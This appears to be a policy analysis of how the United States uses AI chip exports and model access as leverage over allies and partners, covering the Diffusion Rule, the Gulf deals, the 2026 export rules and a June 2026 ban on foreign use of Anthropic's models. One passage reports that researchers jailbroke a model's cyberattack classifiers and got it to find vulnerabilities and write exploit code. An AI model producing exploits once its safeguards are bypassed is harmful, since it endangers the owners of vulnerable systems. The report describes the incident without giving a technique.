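A strategy of control would keep the best chips and models within a small group of allies. Its supporters expect dramatic advances soon, and they fear that a host government could steal models from a data centre on its soil or seize the building. A strategy of diffusion would sell American technology as widely and quickly as possible, before Chinese suppliers establish themselves. Its supporters tend to think AI will spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, so export controls would reduce sales and gain little time.

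Under a strategy of leverage, the United States would sell chips country by country in exchange for concessions. Some supporters of this strategy want only concessions about AI, such as protection against theft, reports of serious incidents and a register of where the chips are. Others would also ask for military bases, votes at the UN or reduced ties with Huawei.

Control is a form of denial, and diffusion gives up leverage because a buyer that will get the chips anyway has no reason to make concessions. Only the third strategy tries to change what partners do, and it requires Washington to judge correctly how much they want the chips. Washington gives away a major technology for minor favours if it asks for too little, and buyers may turn to China if it asks for too much. An industry source told Winter-Levy that setting a quota for each country would create a "trustometer", a public ranking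 of how far the United States trusts each one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration created such a ranking on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials argued that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction and mount cyberattacks, but could also bring large benefits in the hands of trusted users. They divided the world into three groups:

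- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost without restriction.
- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy none, as before.
- All other countries, well over a hundred of them, could buy chips up to a limit.

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives the limits in terms of Nvidia's H100, then a common AI chip. A company in the middle group could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Above that level, imports were capped at 50,000 for the whole country between 2025 and 2027.

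Countries in the middle group could get more chips in three ways. A government could double its country's limit to 100,000 by signing an agreement with Washington and adopting American technology standards and protections. A local company could apply for trusted status, which required strict security and regular reports and let it buy up to about 320,000 chips over two years. An American cloud company with trusted status could also build data centers in the middle group, but it had to keep most of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than 25 percent of that power in the middle group and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries. A company with a million chips could therefore install up to 250,000 across the group, including at most 70,000 in India.

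The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed pointed out that India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were all in the middle group. Poland hosts American troops and Israel relies on American arms, so American protection did not by itself earn a country unrestricted access to chips. The rule also set out no way for a country to move from the middle group to the favoured one. The Carnegie Endowment thought this was a mistake, because the prospect of joining the favoured group would have given governments a much better reason to cooperate than a higher limit.

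Nobody can say how well the incentives would have worked, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). Chip companies and several partner governments had objected to the rule. The formal repeal took another eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US government then removed the limits but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. It can therefore still impose new conditions on chips made in Taiwan and sold to a third country.

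### What the Gulf states gave

The UAE began making concessions before the Diffusion Rule existed. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf, partly because it feared they would end up in China. That December the chief executive of G42, the leading Emirati AI company, said the company could not work with both sides and would cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers. G42 reportedly then sold its shares in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security terms that the US government had approved.

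This is probably the clearest change of conduct that American chips have brought about, but it was narrow, covering only one company's suppliers and investments. The Emirati air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in both 2023 and 2024. Washington was also slow to deliver its side of the deal, and Microsoft waited a long time for licences. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Chinese officials cited the delay as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner.

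Trump preferred to bargain with each government separately. On 15 May 2025, two days after the announcement about the Diffusion Rule, he announced in Abu Dhabi an AI campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Under the reported plan, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and to bring its rules against the diversion of technology closer to American ones.

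Saudi Arabia wanted chips for Humain, a state-owned AI company launched the same week. It offered mainly money, pledging to invest $600 billion in the United States and raising that to almost $1 trillion in November 2025. That month the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

The investment pledges are weak evidence of leverage. The Saudi pledge is close to the country's annual economic output, and the UAE's separate pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years is more than twice its annual output. Neither country is likely to pay the full amount, and both would have invested a good deal in America anyway. Saudi Arabia also shows less sign of having distanced itself from China. The head of one Saudi technology fund said in May 2024 that it would drop Chinese partners if Washington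 asked. But Winter-Levy found later that year that Saudi Arabia was expanding joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and had put $400 million into Zhipu, a Chinese model developer.

Washington might have won more concessions from the Gulf states if it had pushed for them. Just before the Gulf deals, the Carnegie Endowment urged it to make those states stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies. But American AI companies were short of capital and electricity, and the United States wanted the Gulf's help with both, which made a flat refusal to supply chips less believable.

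Small licences give Washington more leverage over the Gulf states than the pledges do. The 35,000 chips licensed for G42 were about a third of what the reported plan would have given it in one year. By approving small batches, Washington can check how the buyer treats one delivery before it allows the next, and the buyer always has another delivery to lose. South Korea's reactor loans and Taiwan's fuel licences gave Washington similar repeated opportunities.

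### Pax Silica and the August letter

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a pact to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. By August the pact had about two dozen members.

China was also building a coalition. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) describes as an alternative to American dominance. The State Department responded by drafting a letter to the 35 countries that had signed its "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. According to Stanciuc's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026), the letter would warn them that "to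 be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that they could not belong to both camps.

Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that countries that joined the Chinese initiative would be excluded from the American one. Stanciuc adds that members of the American initiative would get access to shared AI investment opportunities. This makes L, the harm from losing American support, fairly small in the yielding condition. A country outside the pact could still buy chips and rent American cloud services unless Washington made these depend on membership, which the reported passages of the draft do not do. A government might reasonably fear that Washington would add that condition later.

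Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups when the letter leaked. It may be among the hardest to persuade to leave either one, because it supplies minerals that both sides want. American pressure may already have kept other countries from joining both, but the Chinese organisation was only a month old, and many of these governments had their own reasons to stay out. There is no public confirmation that the State Department sent the letter, and no country is known to have left either group because of it. Beijing replied that making countries choose sides served nobody's interests.

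Washington has also offered rewards for choosing American technology. Under its American AI Exports Program, groups of companies that sell complete packages of chips, data centres and models can get faster licence reviews and priority for federal credit, according to the US International Trade Administration. The program excludes Chinese companies and technology. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) suggests that future chip rules could also require foreign buyers to cut ties with Chinese AI companies. The credit resembles the Export-Import Bank loans of the 1970s, but Washington now offers it before a partner has done anything it objects to.

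### Wider licensing in 2026

The Trump administration did not produce a possible replacement for the Diffusion Rule until February 2026, and it dropped the draft within weeks. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the draft would have required American permission for virtually all AI chip exports, to any country. The administration never published the draft, so the official record contains only its title, "AI Action Plan Implementation", which appeared on the government's regulatory review website on 26 February, and a notice of withdrawal on 13 March.

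*US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a document setting out the main condition Washington considered. For exports of 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's country would have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. This would have extended the terms of the Gulf deals to close allies, which Biden had mostly exempted. A former official thought the plan's withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration. The plan also had a staffing problem that the Carnegie Endowment had identified a year earlier. A worldwide licence requirement would mean dozens of negotiations and thousands of decisions, more than the Commerce and State departments had the staff to handle.

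The official text is narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. It also restricts data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is small for a commercial data centre. Chinese shopping and social media companies can still rent chips to run their recommendation systems.

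Data centres that already served Chinese customers above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Commerce Department also said it would watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. This is leverage in the strict sense, since Washington is using the supply of chips to make other governments police Chinese customers.

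EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore had announced it was reviewing the rule, but it is too early to see any other response. Earlier, in July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to re-export American AI chips, ten days after reports that Washington was preparing to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The timing suggests that Malaysia was responding to the threat of losing chips.

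Washington still imposed the licence requirement on Malaysia sixteen months later. It did the same to Singapore, although Singapore was one of the first members of Pax Silica. Washington may have had good reasons, because a permit system does not stop smuggling unless it is enforced. But for the partner, the chance of losing easy access to chips after cooperating (q in the yielding condition) was evidently high. The next government that Washington asks for similar cooperation has less reason to expect a reward.

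### New chips, installed chips and rented computing

Washington's hold over a partner depends on whether the partner is waiting for chips, owns them or rents them.

Refusing new chips is the simplest threat to carry out, since Washington only has to withhold a licence. Installed chips keep running after a quarrel, though the owner cannot easily expand or replace them. The November rule is meant to extend American control over installed chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers changes of use long after the original sale, even if the current owner was not part of it. A data centre in Malaysia that starts renting its chips to a large Chinese company therefore needs an American licence. If it does so without one, the chips still run, and Washington has to rely on fines or refusing the next order.

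A cloud provider can cut off a customer at once. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. The refiner lost access to its email and data and went to court, and Microsoft restored the service within days. The sanctions were European, but the US government could give an American provider a similar order. In June 2026 it showed it was willing to cut off foreign users of AI models.

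Suppose two partners each need 100 units of computing, their needs double every year, and Washington cuts both off. The partner that rents all its computing loses it on the first day. The one that owns its chips loses nothing at first, but has half of what it needs after a year and a quarter after two. This gives the second partner time to negotiate, find other suppliers or wait for a new American president.

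A sudden cut-off is therefore the stronger threat, but carrying it out would show every other foreign customer that its hospitals and banks could lose service overnight, and many would start to move. A refused licence would alarm them less. So Washington probably gets the most leverage from the cloud while it leaves the threat unspoken.

The November rule pushes partners towards renting. American companies can ship chips to their own data centres in the five listed countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments, but a Malaysian company needs a licence. If Microsoft and Amazon therefore build more of Malaysia's data centres, Malaysia will have more computing but less control over it. A host country could still seize the buildings, a danger that Winter-Levy compares to Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956, but it would then have to run them without American support or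 new chips.

### Substitutes for American compute

A partner that wants to replace American chips has few alternatives. China cannot make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, let alone for export, according to Bresnick (2026) in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. Washington has also made Chinese chips riskier to use. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department warned that using certain Huawei AI chips could violate American export controls, because they were probably made with American technology and without a licence. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced an AI project built on 3,000 Huawei chips, then withdrew the statement within a day.

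This position may not last. Supporters of diffusion point out that Chinese production is growing, and that running a finished model does not always require the most advanced chips. A Chinese company might therefore offer a partner adequate local data centres well before it could match Nvidia. Winter-Levy notes that this is why some supporters of leverage want to strike bargains soon.

American models are much easier to replace than American chips, because free Chinese models run well on Nvidia's hardware. Bresnick finds that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia also helps customers run Chinese models. Exporting American chips therefore helps spread Chinese models, which undercuts the administration's aim of leading in both chips and models.

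Running a Chinese open model on American chips suits a partner that wants to limit its exposure to US pressure, because Washington cannot switch off the model or chips the partner already owns. The partner still depends on American suppliers for its next chips, but it avoids the fastest kinds of cut-off. It would also find it easier to drop Huawei's hardware, if Washington demanded that, than to give up every Chinese model, and Washington could hardly check whether it had given up the models.

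Smuggling also weakens the controls. It mostly helps Chinese companies get chips, but traders and data-centre owners in partner countries also earn income from it that they would lose by complying. The Carnegie Endowment observed that smuggling grew in Southeast Asia after Washington restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and predicted that new controls there would move it again. Until the November rule, Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips. Bresnick attributes the rule largely to a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and remote Chinese access to chips outside China.

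Some partners are investing to rely less on American companies. In February 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, which would reduce its dependence on American cloud providers. Most of the chips will probably come from Nvidia, but Nvidia could only refuse new orders, whereas a cloud provider can stop service overnight. The gain in security is worthwhile, though it will take years and a lot of electricity.

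Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews. Such limits would make it harder for partners to replace American models with Chinese ones, and so increase their dependence on the American models, though anyone who had already downloaded a Chinese model could keep using it.

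## The June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut its partners off from a hosted AI model. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners, including those from allied countries, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the most capable models from the American developer Anthropic. It lifted the ban 18 days later.

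### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the ban. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to organisations selected for a programme called Project Glasswing, which would use it to find and fix software flaws.

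According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday and covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

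The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Officials apparently feared that hackers could use such a bypass, or "jailbreak", to reach the full abilities of Mythos.

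Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar point in an open letter asking the White House to lift the ban, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

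Some observers suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Whether the motive was security or this dispute, the ban was not a response to anything an ally had done.

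### A new use of export law

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

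The law firm Mayer Brown considers both the ban's target and its reasoning new. The department had previously claimed authority over a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but not over the model itself. It now also treated a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that providing access to cloud software was not an export as long as no code or technology was transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown also knows of no precedent for applying the military-intelligence power, which is tied to specific countries, to all foreigners.

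An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the ban ended before the courts had much chance to test it. Allies therefore cannot easily tell from the law which American services Washington might cut off next.

### How the ban ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter that allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials.

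The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside computing power for official testing and research.

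According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the letter lifting the controls cites commitments by Anthropic and reserves the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks them or circumstances change. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

### What the allies lost

Every country lost Fable 5, but losing Mythos 5 probably mattered more to allied governments. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report in *Access is Not Safety* that Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to Europe on 2 June, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and NATO were among the organisations with access to Mythos. They could use it to find flaws in critical software before attackers did. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so they had that version for three days at most.

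The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Al Carns, a member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said British researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it.

Few of these users could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and they could still use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. Most of them lost only the advantage of the best model over the next best. A longer ban would have done more harm, as would one covering older models that companies had already built into their work.

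It is less clear when foreign organisations got Mythos 5 back. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say that Europe regained access on 1 July, when the ban ended, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's international members. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models.

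### How allied governments responded

The European Commission said on 14 June that it was assessing the ban's effect on European users and that controls on advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. The next day its executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as reported in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She asked for cooperation with Washington on powerful models and urged Europe to quickly adopt measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

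Prime Minister Keir Starmer's officials spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone than for one ally (City AM, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the ban showed why the country needed "sovereign AI capability" (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*).

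France was hosting the G7 summit at Evian from 15 to 17 June, so President Emmanuel Macron could raise the ban with Trump in person. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On the summit's last day, the heads of several AI companies joined the leaders for a working session on access to frontier models, which the G7 Research Group describes as a first for the G7.

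The German and Japanese governments seem to have said little in public. In Germany the main complaint came from industry. Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, said that Germany and Europe depended on the goodwill of the American government for the strongest models, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Just before the ban, Canada had published a national AI strategy in which it promised alliances with like-minded countries so that Canadians would have a choice of AI tools.

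### Money spent since June

The ban gave these governments a new argument for plans they already had, but it seems to have produced little new spending by late 2026. The Commission had proposed its technology sovereignty package earlier in June, and Britain had already set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers.

The largest European step since the ban is a tender for up to seven very large AI data centres, which the Commission opened on 30 July. The tender offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. But the plan dates from February 2025, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) finds that the public commitment has shrunk since then.

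In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robots and factories. Brookings does not connect the project with the ban. The project will still rely on American hardware, because it will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. No allied government is publicly known to have cancelled a contract with an American AI company because of the ban.

Six months is a short time to change a national budget, so the lack of new money does not show that governments have stopped worrying. Carter's plan to withdraw troops from South Korea, like the Anthropic ban, was not a response to anything the ally had done. It revived talk of a South Korean bomb, but the weapons programme had not resumed by the time he dropped the plan. The Anthropic ban ended much sooner, which may likewise have made allies less willing to pay for alternatives.

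### Did the ban strengthen Washington's hand?

Washington made its demands of Anthropic and asked nothing of the allies. Foreign users lost the models and got them back as a side effect. Britain and Japan could not have prevented the loss, and Britain got no exemption for helping to test Fable 5. In the yielding condition, p (the chance of losing American support after defying Washington) and q (the chance of losing it even after complying) were both 1 during the ban, so the ban itself gave the United States no leverage over its allies.

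The ban may still affect later bargaining. Axios presents advanced models as a new instrument of American influence, at a time when the White House judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race. The allies' behaviour in June gives this view some support. Britain and France both appealed to Trump for access, and neither is known to have threatened anything in return. In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact, which France had at first opposed joining. The ban did not stop the EU from joining, though it may have had nothing to do with the decision.

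Allies learned that Washington was willing to cut off a hosted model, which raises p, and that it might do so whatever they did, which raises q. They also got a better idea of how much they would miss the models, which for some probably raises L, the harm from losing them. Some invented numbers show how these changes could work together.

| | p | q | L | Leverage, (p − q) × L | Expected loss of an ally that complies, q × L |
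|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 0.3 | 0.05 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| After the ban | 0.5 | 0.25 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| After the ally builds a substitute | 0.5 | 0.25 | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

American leverage grows at first in this example, because the allies now take the threat more seriously. But even an ally that always complies now expects to lose much more. A substitute that halves L would have reduced that ally's expected loss by only 1 before the ban, but would reduce it by 7.5 now, so the ally has more reason to pay for one. If it does, Washington ends up with less leverage than it had before the ban.

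So Axios could be right about the next year or two but wrong about the next decade. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that American leverage will last only while American models are far enough ahead to be worth having and the terms are credible enough for allies to accept. If p had risen without q, Washington would have had the extra leverage with much less hedging. It could have got closer to that outcome by exempting allies that cooperated.

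The administration's wider policy did not help its credibility. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, pointed out that it favoured selling advanced chips to China while banning Britain from American models. Doubts about access have continued since the ban ended. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) cites a September *Financial Times* report that the British institute had not been offered Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1. British officials suspect that the American government now influences such decisions, though this is unconfirmed.

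The June ban was also a clumsy threat because it took the models away from Americans too. A future order could apply to customers in particular countries, whom a provider can probably identify more easily than it can check each user's nationality. Washington could then cut off one ally with much less harm to the United States, which would make a threat to do so more believable.

### Proposals for guaranteed access

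At Evian, the G7 leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A source in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* said the partners could be countries or companies. The leaders pledged closer coordination on frontier AI, and Euronext reported that Macron expected progress on wider access, but neither guaranteed access. Nine days after the summit, Washington released Mythos 5 to its first trusted partners, which were American.

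Chicago Policy Review proposes a more formal framework. Washington would tell allies in advance what determines the level of capability they receive, when it may restrict their access, and what protection they have against a sudden cut-off. In return, allies would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, and control who uses the models. Washington could still cut off their access, but only in an emergency.

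This would be the kind of assurance Gerzhoy recommends, because it would lower q for allies that kept their commitments. It would also benefit Washington, since an ally with guaranteed access has something to lose by misbehaving. But a president who can issue an export ban in an evening could probably suspend the framework almost as quickly, unless Congress wrote it into law.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment prefers arrangements under which a cut-off would also hurt the United States. In an interview with Tom Reed a week into the ban, he recommended deals in which an ally hosts data centres that American developers need and gets guaranteed access to their best models in return. American companies are short of electricity, so some allies have a lot to offer. The guarantee would have to come from the US government, because a developer cannot promise to ignore an export order. Anthropic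 had to stop serving its foreign customers in June even though it wanted to continue.

Leicht also wants allies to specialise in things that AI will make more valuable but cannot replace. A model may design a new medicine, for example, but somebody still has to test it and build the factory. Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at this kind of work, so the United States would come to rely on them too. Taiwan's importance to American chip companies led Washington to press for factories in Arizona, which suggests a limit to the strategy. Reed acknowledges the same problem in summarising the interview and expects the United States to keep the greater leverage.

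### A shared allied model

The most ambitious proposal is for allies to build a frontier model together. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest that a small group of countries could begin by pooling chips, electricity, researchers and data, and admit others later. Newer training methods let data centres in different countries work on the same model, so no single country would need to supply all the power. Members would be sure of access to the model. They would also have a say in how developers trained and tested it, which access to somebody else's model does not provide. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey consider this say important for safety. They concede that nobody has yet used the most promising of the new training methods at the scale of the largest models, and that Europe has only about a tenth as much AI compute as the United States.

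Leicht estimated in June that a competitive project would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. By that estimate, the cost had risen to about $600 billion by December. The original figure averages $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies were expected to invest in 2026. The other G7 members, together with partners such as South Korea and Australia, could afford it. But no finance ministry is likely to pay its share of an investment with no clear customers, and Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

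The project would also need American help at the start, so the allies would be most exposed to American pressure while it was under way. Leicht's rough guess is that it would take 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, about a hundred times as many as Noetra plans to use. Its developers would also work much more slowly without American coding agents. Washington could refuse to supply either, or retaliate through tariffs or intelligence sharing. An administration that thought Fable 5 too dangerous for foreigners would have little reason to export the chips for a European equivalent it could not control.

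Brookings recommends a cheaper approach that it calls modular sovereignty. Allies would keep buying most of their AI from the United States but build enough of their own capacity at selected points to survive a cut-off. They could stockpile chips, make sure their software can move between cloud providers, and keep open models as a fallback. Governments could also agree to buy each other's AI systems for hospitals, power grids and railways, which would give the developers a reliable market.

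Even this might annoy Washington. Brookings notes that the State Department's draft letter of August warned partners against joining "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, so it could also apply to a project among allies. But the United States can't easily block open models and portable software, which would have replaced much of what most users lost in June. They would help less at an organisation like ENISA, which needs the strongest model available because attackers may have one nearly as good.

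## Private companies as owners of AI supply

Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers in June 2026, so the US government had to order it to stop. In the nuclear cases, the government rarely had to overrule an American fuel supplier, because the government owned the enrichment plants.

### Who held the goods

The US government ran every enrichment plant in the country until the 1990s. Until the late 1970s it also enriched nearly all the fuel for reactors outside the communist world. Private companies such as Westinghouse built the reactors, but they needed a government licence to export one, and the buyer often needed a government loan, as South Korea did in 1975. Officials had to sign several documents before a client got anything, so Washington could apply pressure by not signing.

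AI supply usually continues until Washington acts. Chips for China and some other countries need a licence, but an American company can normally sell a partner cloud services or access to a model without seeking permission. To stop the sale, officials have to write a rule, issue an order or persuade the company not to sell. The company can lobby against them, design a product that falls outside the rule, or sue.

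Government ownership of supply did not always preserve US leverage. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the enrichment plants, stopped taking new orders because all its capacity was committed. It also made some existing contracts conditional, including Brazil's. The next year Brazil agreed to buy reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States had lost some of its leverage over Brazil without any lobbying by companies.

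### Nvidia and the Chinese market

After the first American controls on AI chips in 2022, Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed just within the limits. Washington tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia wrote down its inventory by $5.5 billion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called export control "a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). The administration reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

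Huang then lobbied for permission to sell the H200, a much stronger chip. Trump agreed after meeting President Xi Jinping in late 2025, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications one by one. The government took a share through a 25 percent tariff, so the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to enter the United States before going on to China. The government probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

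Nvidia also had help inside and outside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a nearly $10.5 million campaign to protect the industry's sales to China. Much of the campaign went through the Semiconductor Industry Association. Trump also wanted good relations with Beijing and might have allowed some sales without any lobbying.

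Nvidia won the policy it wanted but sold fewer chips than it had hoped. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Even if all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would have been a sixth of the number waiting in Hong Kong.

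The arrangement broke down in November 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. They also suspect the former executive of being a Chinese spy, which China denies. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason, though the chips piled up in Hong Kong would have been a sufficient one.

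Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia influenced enforcement as well as policy. Commerce officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In August 2025 Nvidia contacted the investigators and told them that Kessler had approved the contact, according to an official cited in AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Nvidia says it consults officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance, and the Commerce Department says it enforces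 the rules strictly. No public evidence shows that the contact changed the investigation.

Trump suggested that the response was also slow because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed well before the government required it to. It did so in June 2025, according to a government statement reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

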